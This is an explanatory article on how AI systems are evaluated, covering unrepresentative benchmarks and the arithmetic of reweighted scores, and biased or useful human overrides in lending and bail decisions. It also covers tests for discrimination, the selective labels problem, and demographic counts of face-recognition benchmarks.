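# Unrepresentative benchmarks and biased human overrides in the evaluation of AI systems

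## How AI systems are scored and how people review their outputs

Evaluators test an AI system, usually before anyone relies on it, by running it on cases whose right answers they already know and counting how often it gets them right. In lending, medicine, hiring and criminal justice, a loan officer, doctor, recruiter or judge often reads the system's output and then makes the final decision. These decisions can be better or worse than the test suggested for two reasons. The test cases may not resemble the people the system later serves, which makes the score too high or too low. The reviewer may also reject a correct output, sometimes out of prejudice against the person it concerns, or improve the decision by rejecting a wrong one.

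### One loan application, from test to decision

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an imaginary loan-approval system from data collection to use. A team collects records of 1,000 people's debts, income, occupation and whether they repaid a past loan. Repayment is the label, the answer the system must predict. The team trains a model on 600 of the records, adjusting it until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, and uses another 100 to choose between versions. It sets aside the last 300 for the final test, because a model can score higher on records already used to develop it than on new ones.

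To score the model's answers on those 300 records, the team needs a metric, a rule for counting successes and failures. The simplest is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy treats all errors alike, but some errors matter more than others to the people involved. An applicant fears a false negative, here a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The lender may care more about a false positive, a loan to someone who will not repay. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, describes a similar choice for employers. One firm may want high recall, so that it misses few strong candidates, while another may want high precision, so that it lets few weak ones through.

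A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for measuring and comparing AI systems, though usage varies. Suresh and Guttag reserve the word for outside data sets that a team uses in addition to its own 300 held-back records. The International Network calls any set of test tasks an "evaluation", and notes that others call it a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The difference hardly matters when asking who is in the test data, because a team's own test set and a famous public one can both leave people out.

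Once the bank starts using the model, it produces a number between 0 and 1 for each new applicant. Someone has to choose the thresholds that turn this number into advice such as "low risk" or "high risk". A loan officer reads the advice, perhaps along with documents the model never received, and approves or refuses the loan. A decision that departs from the advice is called an override. The test scored only the model's output, not the officer's decision, which determines whether the applicant gets the loan.

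### Representative of a stated population

A system's use population is the people or cases it is applied to once it is in use. Suresh and Guttag point out that this population is not guaranteed to resemble the people in the team's data. Evaluation bias is the distortion that results when the test data or the metric does not match the use population. "Bias" here has its statistical sense of systematic rather than random error, so it can occur without anyone being prejudiced.

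Whether data are representative depends on the population they are meant to represent. Data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly, and Boston data from thirty years ago may also represent Boston badly today. The relevant population is often not the general public. A bank that lends mainly to farmers, for example, needs test records from farmers, because a test set that mirrored the national census would not represent its borrowers.

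A dataset can match the population's proportions and still include too few people from a small group to train or test a model well on that group. Suresh and Guttag imagine medical data on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom about 5% are pregnant. Even a perfectly representative sample would give a model little data on pregnancy to learn from. A test set of 300 records with the same proportions would include about 15 pregnant people, too few for a dependable error rate. To get one, an evaluator has to collect a disproportionately large number of these records and then report the group's score separately. Researchers call such separate reporting disaggregated evaluation.

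Better statistics do not fix an unrepresentative test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two need different margins of error, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider universe. But "similar questions" means similar to those the benchmark's makers chose. If the use population brings other kinds of cases, no margin of error calculated from the benchmark accounts for the difference. The bank needs what the International Network calls external validity, which means that results from the test carry over to real conditions.

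### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework because they found the phrase "biased data" too vague to act on. The framework sorts problems by the stage at which they arise. The categories overlap, and one system can have problems from several of them.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world accurately, and the world's inequities lead to harmful results | Word representations learned from large bodies of text link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
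| Representation bias | The data used for development hold too little of some part of the population | A model trained mostly on Western photographs does worse on "bridegroom" pictures from Pakistan or India |
| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing that matters | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same data mean different things | A general language tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for a threat |
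| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens the gap between groups | Developers make a model more compact, and its errors on rare cases grow |
| Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not represent the use population | Face-analysis benchmarks contain few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system differently from how its developers meant it to work | Courts use a score built to predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

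The list of seven comes from the version published in 2021. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, listed six and omitted learning bias. Both versions circulate, and their summary definitions of evaluation bias also differ. The 2019 definition covered test populations that "do not equally represent" the parts of the use population, as well as metrics unsuited to how people will use the model. The 2021 definition mentions only benchmark data that do not represent the use population, and treats a badly chosen metric as something that makes the problem worse. "Equally" can be read as requiring equal numbers from every group, which suits a comparison between groups. Another reading requires the use population's actual proportions, which suit an estimate of the average score, and a benchmark can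 pass on one reading and fail on the other.

The glossary in NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) stays close to the 2019 wording. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) explains that ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report, calls evaluation bias "coverage bias" and classifies it under data bias. Google's teaching material for developers uses "coverage bias" for a gap in training data, so readers have to check which data a writer means by the term.

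Suresh and Guttag also put the stages into symbols, and these make plain why human review belongs under deployment bias. Call the trained model *f* and the metric *k*. The score is then

*E* = *k*(*f*, *X′*, *Y′*),

where *X′* stands for the recorded facts about the test cases and *Y′* for their labels. The decision in a real case is

*d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*),

where *x* is the new case, *z* is any outside information, and *h* is the way a person or institution turns all this into a decision. Evaluation bias enters through *k*, *X′* and *Y′*. The reviewer is in *h*, and *h* appears nowhere in *E*. A bank could build a benchmark that mirrored its applicants perfectly, and the score would still carry no information about what its loan officers do with the advice. NIST concedes the general point in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which recommends benchmarks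 as a common instrument, handy when time or expertise is short, but one that cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

Deployment bias means harm, so an override that corrects the model's mistake should not count as deployment bias. The 2019 text was unclear about this because it defined deployment bias as occurring where *h* "does not simply replicate" the model's predictions and introduces unexpected behaviour, which makes copying the model look like the ideal. The 2021 text omits the remark about replication. It also lists automation bias, which leads reviewers to copy the model too faithfully, among the ways human use causes harm.

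### A weakness in the model and a test that misses it

People often confuse evaluation bias with bias in the training data. The training data cause a weakness that the benchmark then fails to reveal. Suresh and Guttag drew this distinction in 2019 when discussing commercial face-analysis tools, which did far worse on dark-skinned women in the Gender Shades audit. They wrote that a shortage of such faces in the training data probably caused the errors, and that the common benchmarks contained so few of them that the errors barely lowered a developer's scores.

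The two faults therefore need different remedies. If the loan team adds records of young applicants to its test set, it can see the model's errors on that group, but the model still makes them. The model may improve if the team adds such records to the training set alone, but the old test will barely show the improvement. The two faults tend to occur together. The team drew its 300 test records and 600 training records from the same 1,000, so any group it missed when collecting the data is missing from both sets.

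Unrepresentative tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose the bank tests its model on a benchmark full of self-employed people with irregular incomes, whose repayment is hard to predict, but lends mostly to salaried workers. The model may get a poor score even if it predicts repayment well for the salaried workers.

Adding data does not always improve a model. Suresh and Guttag describe a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the results for women improve. Her colleague builds a hiring model on ratings that people gave to past candidates and sees that it favours men. He adds many more women, but nothing changes because the ratings he used as labels were at fault. Even a test set with enough women would not have revealed the problem if its answer key used the same ratings, since the model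 would have scored as correct whenever it reproduced the raters' preference.

A flawed benchmark also affects more systems than a flawed training set, which harms only the models trained on it. Many developers tune their work to the same public benchmark and have little reason to fix problems it leaves out. The 2019 text quotes the statistician D. J. Hand as saying that the problem grows as more people adopt a collection for comparisons.

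### Why a reviewer accepts or rejects an output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is good reason to reject it. Google gives the example of engineers who were eager to install a model for spotting defective sprockets, although its precision and recall were both 15% lower than the human inspectors'. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes overreliance, where people stop noticing the system's faults, from overcompliance, where they defer to it against the evidence in front of them.

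One of the workbook's hypothetical teaching cases combines overcompliance with unrepresentative data. Developers build a tool to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech, using recordings of native English speakers, mostly from one region. Doctors across the country adopt it. The tool wrongly flags patients who speak differently, and doctors defer to it even though they had correctly judged those patients healthy from memory and concentration tests. The harm occurs because the doctors don't override the tool when they should.

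A prejudiced override is the opposite failure, in which the reviewer rejects a correct output because of who the applicant is. For example, two applicants get the same "low risk" score, and the loan officer refuses the one with the foreign name. The officer may not know why they did so. Schwartz and colleagues define implicit bias as an unconscious belief or association that can affect how people take in information and act on it. They also describe selective adherence, which means following a system's advice more often when it fits one's stereotypes. Prejudice can therefore also lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output. An officer who distrusts foreigners may accept a mistaken "high risk" score for a foreign applicant but question the same mistake for someone else. The bank's log records the unjust refusal as agreement with the model, so a count of overrides will miss it.

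Some bad overrides have nothing to do with prejudice. Leslie and colleagues use "automation-distrust bias" for the tendency to disregard useful output because of scepticism about the technology or too much faith in one's own expertise. In their example, doctors reject a system's warnings of very early breast cancer because they cannot see the cancer themselves. The doctors distrust the software, which may harm patients, but not necessarily one group more than another.

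Many overrides are correct. The reviewer may have private information, meaning facts about a case that the system does not have, which Suresh and Guttag's formula represents as *z*. For example, an applicant may show the loan officer a contract for a better job, signed last week, when the model has only last year's income. Leslie and colleagues want organisations to train reviewers to look for such facts, because a statistical prediction rests on patterns across a population that an individual may not fit.

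A reviewer can also accept the model's estimate but disagree about how to act on it. Suresh and Guttag note that in predictive policing, the police may most want to avoid missing a dangerous person, while the communities they police may most want to avoid false accusations. A loan officer whose bank has decided to support new businesses could reasonably approve applicants above the usual risk threshold. This goal is legitimate as long as the officer applies it to everyone, but it starts to look like an excuse if only some founders benefit.

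The distinction matters for policy because the obvious remedies conflict. Urging reviewers to question the machine reduces automation bias but lets their prejudices influence more decisions. Forbidding overrides prevents that, but it also stops reviewers from using information that only they have. Schwartz and colleagues warn that assuming human control or awareness will remedy bias "is not a recipe for success", and the Alzheimer's case shows that the machine's output can itself need correcting.

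A reviewer's motive for an override is hard to infer from records, since a log may show only that a loan officer refused someone whom the model rated "low risk". Researchers often look for an equal-score disparity, a difference in how reviewers treat members of two groups who received the same score. Such a gap suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because the officer may have had private information that differed between the groups. Researchers also can't check directly whether the officer or the model was right about a refused applicant, because that applicant never got a loan to repay. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases decided one way.

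## The arithmetic of unrepresentative tests and biased overrides

### The average score as a weighted mean

A benchmark's headline score is usually an average over all its items, so it depends on how many of those items come from each group. Suppose a test has *n* items. Of these, *n*(*g*) come from group *g*, and the model answers *c*(*g*) of them correctly. The score *S* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Multiplying and dividing each group's term by *n*(*g*) turns it into a weighted mean:

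*S* = Σ *c*(*g*) / *n* = Σ [*n*(*g*) / *n*] × [*c*(*g*) / *n*(*g*)] = Σ *w*(*g*) × *s*(*g*).

Here *w*(*g*) is the group's share of the test and *s*(*g*) is the model's score on that group. The average for the people the system later serves is the same sum with their shares, *u*(*g*), in place of the test's. With only two groups, A and B, subtracting one sum from the other gives

test score − score in use = [*u*(B) − *w*(B)] × [*s*(A) − *s*(B)].

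The error is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A test with far too few B cases still gives the right average for a model that does equally well on both groups. The average is most inflated for a model that does well on the over-represented group and badly on the other, like model X below.

| | Score on group A | Score on group B | Average if B is 5% | Average if B is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
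| Model X | 98% | 70% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| Model Y | 95% | 90% | 94.75% | 94% |

If group B makes up 5% of the test but 20% of the users, a buyer who goes by the test score picks X, although Y would serve the users better. The test overstates X's performance for these users by 4.2 points and Y's by only 0.75. X leads by 3 points on group A and trails by 20 on group B, so if *b* is B's share, X's overall lead is 3(1 − *b*) − 20*b*, or 3 − 23*b*. Y overtakes X when *b* exceeds 3/23, about 13%.

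The ranking flips only if each model is better on one of the groups and the shares of B in the test and among the users fall on opposite sides of 13%. A model that leads on both groups will lead under any mix. If B made up 5% of the test and 10% of the users, the scores would be wrong, but the test would still pick the better model.

A developer also gains little in benchmark score by fixing a weakness that the benchmark barely covers. When B makes up 5% of the test, raising X's score on B from 70% to 90% adds one point to its average, the same as raising its score on A by just over one point.

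### Reweighting and its limits

If the evaluator knows each group's score and its true share of the users, they can correct the overall score simply by weighting each group by that share instead of its share of the test. Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes it as splitting the population into groups of similar members, estimating quality within each group, and averaging the estimates using the true group sizes as weights. The groups need not be demographic. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrites test questions in different writing styles, groups the questions by difficulty because hard ones may be lost in rewriting more often, which would make the new test too easy.

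The same correction can be applied to each tested case. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a system has 8,000 users in group A and 2,000 in group B, and the evaluator randomly selects 950 users from A and 50 from B. Each tested user then represents about 8.4 users in A or 40 in B.

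This method works only if every user had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the test contains nobody from group B, there is no score to weight by 20%, and the true score on B could be anything from 0 to 100%. X's average could then lie anywhere between 78.4% and 98.4%, and Y's between 76% and 96%, so the evaluator cannot tell which is better. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) places the same condition on its formula for deployment-weighted scores, requiring that any kind of case that occurs in use can also occur in the test. It also assumes that cases of the same kind turn out the same way in the test and in use.

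That second assumption can fail even when every group is present. The 50 tested members of B might all be volunteers who are comfortable with computers, in which case weighting them by 40 applies their good results to 2,000 people who are not like them. Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't help, as Kawano and colleagues showed with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of replies they received from language models. They drew samples in which replies the participants had rejected appeared about twice as often as other replies, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The error persisted as the sample grew, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it much less often.

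User feedback, by contrast, tends to understate a chatbot's quality, because people who bother to rate it have often just seen it fail. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% based on raw feedback and 83% after correction.

Scores on small groups are also more subject to chance. If X gets 70% of 50 B items right, the usual 95% margin of error on that score is about 13 points either way. For the 950 A items it is less than one point. Reweighting raises B's share of the average from 5% to 20%, so the margin on X's average grows from about 1.1 points to 2.6. Y's true lead in use is 1.6 points, but the margin on the measured lead is about 3.3 points if the two models' errors are independent. The reweighted test favors the right model on average, but 50 B items are too few to establish that Y is better. Halving a group's margin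 takes four times as many items from that group.

Kawano and colleagues offer a less demanding remedy for small groups. Their model pulls each group's estimate toward a value predicted from all the groups, and pulls hardest where the group's own estimate is least certain. This made estimates more accurate on the two datasets where they could check every answer, but it can make neglected groups harder to detect. Suppose groups' true scores typically lie within about 5 points of 95%. A group with 50 items and a measured score of 70% would then get an estimate of about 86%. If the group really is an exception, this adjustment hides much of the failure the evaluator was looking for.

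### Cases a benchmark leaves out

When a benchmark excludes some cases altogether, an evaluator can still work out how different they would need to be to change the result. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the calculation. Let *W* be the share of the full population that the benchmark excludes, and let Δ be the lead of one model over another. If whole test questions are missing, then

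Δ(full population) = (1 − *W*) × Δ(kept) + *W* × Δ(excluded).

This is the weighted mean again, applied to a difference between models. Li rearranges it in terms of *c*, the amount by which the lead shrinks between the kept cases and the excluded ones. The order reverses exactly when *c* exceeds a break-even threshold,

*c*\* = |Δ(kept)| / *W*.

Model X leads model Y by 3 points on a benchmark that leaves out group B, which makes up 20% of users. The overall order reverses if X's lead is more than 3 / 0.2, or 15, points smaller in B than on the benchmark. X is actually 20 points behind in B, a drop of 23 points, so Y is better overall. The evaluator can calculate the 15-point threshold without testing anyone in B, then ask whether a drop that large is plausible, but can find the actual drop only by testing B. With no assumptions about the missing cases, a 3-point lead is unsafe even if the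 benchmark leaves out only 3% of cases, since X might get every missing case wrong and Y every one right.

Li then audited ten widely reused benchmarks for knowledge graphs, citation prediction, product recommendation and document retrieval to see how much of the full population each left out. The full population was not available for three of them. The other seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of their populations, and six excluded more than half. Five of the ten had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. The percentages are not comparable because the benchmarks count different things, such as entities, pairs of users and products, or search topics. Li chose the ten for their popularity, so they are not a random sample of benchmarks.

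A benchmark that excludes a large share of cases could rank models wrongly. Li checked whether this happened with WN18RR, a benchmark built from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. The models predict missing links between these sets by ranking candidate answers. WN18RR keeps 41,105 of the 112,199 sets that have the relevant kinds of link, and the rest are still available in WordNet. Li trained five models on the larger collection, added a baseline that ranks candidates by popularity, and compared all 15 pairs with and without the excluded candidates. Li scored each model by AUC, the share of wrong candidates that it ranks below the right one.

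One of the 15 pairs reversed. The model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.0057 on the kept candidates, but ConvE led by 0.0104 once Li added the rest. The threshold for a reversal was 0.0090, and the actual change was 0.0253. Even this reversal is fragile. Li did not adjust the margins of error for having made 15 comparisons. The reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded sets to have as many links as the kept ones, and it did not occur under the more common metric for this task, which rewards placing the right answer near the top of the list.

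Li found a similar result for three popular sets of programming problems, SWE-bench Lite, SWE-bench Verified and BigCodeBench-Hard, each selected from a larger set. There was no established reversal between any of them and its parent set, and about as many pairs changed order as would with random selections of the same size.

Reversals were easier to find where models had helped to choose the questions. MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, dropped questions that most of a panel of eight models had answered correctly in an older test, MMLU. Among 154 systems, Li found 36 established reversals between the retained questions and the full MMLU. In every case the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2, the model family with half the votes on the panel. Li also cites earlier work on predicting chemical modifications of proteins, where an apparent improvement reversed in seven of eight tasks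 once the excluded cases were restored.

Li's results suggest that an unrepresentative test often ranks models correctly even when their scores are wrong, as the arithmetic predicts when one model is better nearly everywhere. They don't measure how often a benchmark that leaves out a group of people picks the wrong model, because all these populations consist of items such as word senses, products and programming problems. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) did involve people, and its results fit the same pattern. It compared models on how closely they reproduced the difference between homeowners' and renters' views in a housing experiment. Reweighting the human respondents by party and home ownership raised the best model's error from 0.044 to 0.114, but it was still the best model.

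A stable ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two systems. It helps less in deciding whether a system is good enough to use at all, because that decision depends on the score itself.

### A reviewer who overrides the recommendation

Now suppose the test is perfectly representative and a person reviews the output. A court uses a tool that predicts whether defendants will miss their court date. Two groups, C and D, each contain 1,000 people, and the tool recommends release for all of them. In each group, 100 people would miss court if released. The recommendation is right for 90% of each group, so a disaggregated evaluation would show no difference in accuracy between them.

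The reviewer detains 20% of group C and 35% of group D, choosing people at random within each group. Of the 900 people in each group who would have come to court, this wrongly detains 180 in C and 315 in D. It also detains 20 people in C and 35 in D who would have missed court. The final decisions are right for 74% of group C and 62% of group D, a loss of 16 and 28 percentage points that no score computed from the tool's output would reveal.

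Random detention is an extreme case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, divides the influences on a judge that are missing from the tool's data into useful information, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise, such as the judge's own fatigue. A reviewer who detains people at random adds only noise, and adds more of it for group D.

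Suppose a different reviewer has useful private information and detains anyone, in either group, with at least a 20% chance of missing court. From the case files, the reviewer picks out 200 people in group C, of whom 80 (40%) would miss court, and 350 in group D, of whom 84 (24%) would. Both rates are above 20%, so the reviewer detains everyone picked out.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court if released | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
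| **Random reviewer:** detained | 200 | 350 |
| Wrongly detained | 180 | 315 |
| Missed court among those released | 10% | 10% |
| **Reviewer with one rule:** detained | 200 | 350 |
| Wrongly detained | 120 | 266 |
| Missed court among those released | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The two reviewers have identical override rates, even though one treats the groups differently for no reason and the other holds both to the same standard. Unequal override rates therefore do not prove prejudice, even when the tool gave everyone the same recommendation and the groups are equally likely to miss court overall. The rates may differ because the files distinguish risky from safe people less clearly in one group than in the other.

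That doesn't make the second reviewer's decisions fair in every sense. Group D still has more than twice as many needless detentions, and a critic could reasonably object to a rule with that effect. The 20% cut-off also treats one missed court date as equal to four needless detentions, which is a value judgement. But to fix the problem, a court would need better files on group D or a different cut-off, and training the reviewer to be less prejudiced would not help.

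Equal override rates can also hide bias. If group D were much safer than group C, a reviewer who detained 20% of each would have equal override rates but would be holding D to a harsher standard.

### Tests for prejudice

Testing for an equal-score disparity is better than comparing raw override rates because it controls for differences between the groups that the tool's score already reflects. Private information, like that of the reviewer with one rule, could still explain the disparity. Statisticians call this weakness omitted-variable bias.

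Adding more controls can also hide a disparity. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a US Supreme Court case about the Duke Power Company, which required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement kept out many Black employees and had little to do with the work. An analyst who compared only employees with the same schooling would have removed the disparity at issue. In the bail example, controlling for a reviewer's own note that a defendant "seemed unreliable" could also hide a disparity if the reviewer writes that more readily about group D.

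Jung and colleagues propose using all the recorded facts to estimate each person's risk, then comparing decisions among people of equal estimated risk, with no other controls. A diploma, for example, then counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. They then calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the disparity away. They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one, and the gap was larger than a conventional analysis with every available control had shown.

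Outcome tests don't require knowing what the reviewer saw. The economist Gary Becker proposed them for lending. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, those it approves should repay more often than white borrowers, so a higher repayment rate among minority borrowers suggests a double standard. In the bail example, if the reviewer applies a harsher standard to group D, the members of D whom the reviewer releases should be unusually safe.

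The random reviewer passes this test. In both groups, 10% of the people released miss their court dates, because detaining people at random doesn't lower the average risk of those who remain. An outcome test assumes that the reviewer tries to detain the riskiest people first, so it can miss prejudice when the reviewer detains people at random.

An outcome test can also suggest prejudice where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives the example of police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers therefore succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%. Police seem to apply a lower threshold to Black drivers, although the threshold is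 the same. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because the test measures the average chance among the drivers searched rather than the threshold for searching them.

Simoiu and colleagues also construct two imaginary police forces with identical statistics. Both search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and both find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue. Yet one force sets a lower bar for searching red drivers and the other a lower bar for searching blue drivers, so no one can tell from the search and success rates alone which force is which. Simoiu and colleagues' method estimates the bars directly, but it must assume a particular shape for the distribution of risk in each group. Applying it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that outcome tests can also mislead in practice.

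*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines two tests, checking whether a group gets favourable decisions less often and whether its members who do get them have better outcomes. Gaebler and Goel prove that when both are true, the group faces a higher bar, provided that the share of people at each risk level who belong to the group rises or falls steadily as risk increases. Roughly, it must be about as hard to tell good risks from bad in one group as in the other. The blue drivers break this condition because their risks are much more spread out, so both signs can appear in a group that does not face a higher bar. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing. Applying their test to 2.8 million California police stops, they found discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in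 searches.

Even the combined test misses the random reviewer, because release rates differ but outcomes do not. An analyst could still detect the problem by looking at accuracy. At the same release rates, the random reviewer's released defendants miss court four times as often as those of the reviewer with useful information. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applies this idea to individual judges. It compares the rate of misconduct among the people a judge released with the rate the tool would have produced if it had released the same number. A judge who overrides the tool only because they prefer to detain more people will match the tool's rate. One with useful private information will have a lower rate, and one who adds noise or prejudice will have a higher rate.

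### Outcomes that the decision hides

That comparison is hard to make because nobody knows what the people a judge detained would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a company that made small loans. Its repayment records could show whether a loan officer was right to approve someone the AI system would have refused. But if the officer refused someone the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. Child protection has a similar gap, where *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for families that staff chose to investigate.

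The missing outcomes distort the comparison in a predictable direction if reviewers are any good. Angelova and colleagues show that using only the released defendants adds an error equal to

[misconduct rate of everyone the tool would release] − [misconduct rate of those among them whom judges did release].

With the reviewer who applies one rule, an analyst who looked only at released defendants would estimate the tool's failure rate at about 2.5%, but 10% of the people it recommended for release would have missed court if all had been released. The reviewer's good overrides make the tool look better than it is, which makes the overrides seem unnecessary. With the random reviewer, both rates are 10%, because random detention leaves a fair sample of the people the tool recommended for release.

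Selective labels are therefore another kind of unrepresentative test, in which the reviewer chooses who is included. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the visible outcomes learns the risk among people a human selected, which can differ from the risk among people in general. As before, reweighting cannot recover outcomes for a kind of applicant that reviewers always refuse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs two assumptions to get exact answers. The first is that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome, and the second is that among cases with the same recorded facts, the missing outcomes resemble the visible ones. The second assumption fails when the reviewer uses private information.

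Without such assumptions, the analyst can only give a range for how often the tool was right. In group C, the random reviewer releases 800 people, of whom 720 come to court, and the outcomes for the other 200 are unknown. The tool's advice was therefore right for between 72% and 92% of the group. In group D, with 350 unknown outcomes, the range is 58.5% to 93.5%. The true figure is 90% in both groups. The more often a reviewer overrides the tool for a group, the less anyone can learn about whether those overrides were justified.

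Researchers narrow the range by using differences between decision-makers. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that lenient reviewers release more people and so reveal more outcomes. Angelova and colleagues use the near-random assignment of cases to judges, and extrapolate from judges with different release rates to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given score were released.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead choose at random which cases come with the tool's advice. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it, and 80 released defendants miss court in the first set but only 60 in the second. Random assignment means both sets contained about the same number of people who would miss court if released. The judges with advice must therefore have detained about 20 more such people, whatever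 the total was. If they detained 50 more people altogether, about 30 of those detentions were needless. This calculation works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. The design measures the difference advice makes to judges' decisions, but gives only a range for how well the tool would do by itself.

### When the reviewer's decision becomes the answer key

An evaluator who lacks outcomes may be tempted to use the reviewer's decisions as the correct answers, because every case has one. Suresh and Guttag give a medical example, in which the pain medication a doctor prescribed is used as a proxy for the pain a patient felt. In the bail example, the court would score the tool by how often it agreed with the random reviewer.

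| System | Truly correct, group C | Truly correct, group D | Agrees with reviewer, group C | Agrees with reviewer, group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everyone | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Knows exactly who will miss court | 100% | 100% | 74% | 62% |
| Copies the reviewer | 74% | 62% | 100% | 100% |

The measured accuracy of the tool that recommends release for everyone drops from 90% to 80% in group C and to 65% in group D. The tool now appears less accurate for group D, but the gap comes entirely from the reviewer. The test counts 550 errors across the two groups, and in 495 of them the tool was right, because the person would have come to court. A system with perfect foresight scores even lower. The system that reproduces the reviewer's double standard scores 100%, and training on these labels would push a developer toward that system.

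As with the hiring model built on biased ratings, a more representative test set would not help, since both groups are already fully represented. The data alone would not reveal the fault either. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label bias fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data, because a real difference between groups and a biased label can look the same. It suggests re-examining a subset of records in more detail or running a dedicated experiment. For the bail tool, a second panel could reread a sample of the files without knowing each defendant's group. The panel might still share the first reviewer's assumptions about who is reliable, and it could not observe whether detained defendants would have come to court.

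## Counts of who and what is in the benchmarks

To use the weighted-mean formula, an evaluator has to know each group's share of the test. Researchers find these shares by counting what is in the test set, without running a model. Counts from before 2025 mostly cover faces, voices and photographs, in test sets that researchers have since supplemented with broader ones. Newer counts mainly cover the questions, languages and countries in tests of language models.

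### Faces and voices

LFW, a collection of celebrity photographs, was for years the standard test of face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that 77.5% of the faces in LFW were male and 83.5% were White. The US government released IJB-A in 2015 as a more geographically diverse alternative. Its makers did not use face-detection software to pick the pictures, because anyone the software missed would have been missing from the test.

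Buolamwini and Gebru counted the people with lighter and darker skin in IJB-A and in Adience, a 2014 benchmark for guessing sex and age from photographs. One of them used a single photograph of each person to rate their skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. They classed types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They then built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of members of six national parliaments.

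| Test set | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Women made up 52% of the people in Adience, so a count by sex alone would have found nothing wrong, but only 7.4% were darker-skinned women. In IJB-A the figure was 4.4%, or 22 people out of 500. If a system misjudged all 22 and got everyone else right, and each person counted once, it would still score 95.6%. (One caption in *Gender Shades* assigns the 4.4% to Adience, but the chart itself and an article in Quartz assign it to IJB-A.)

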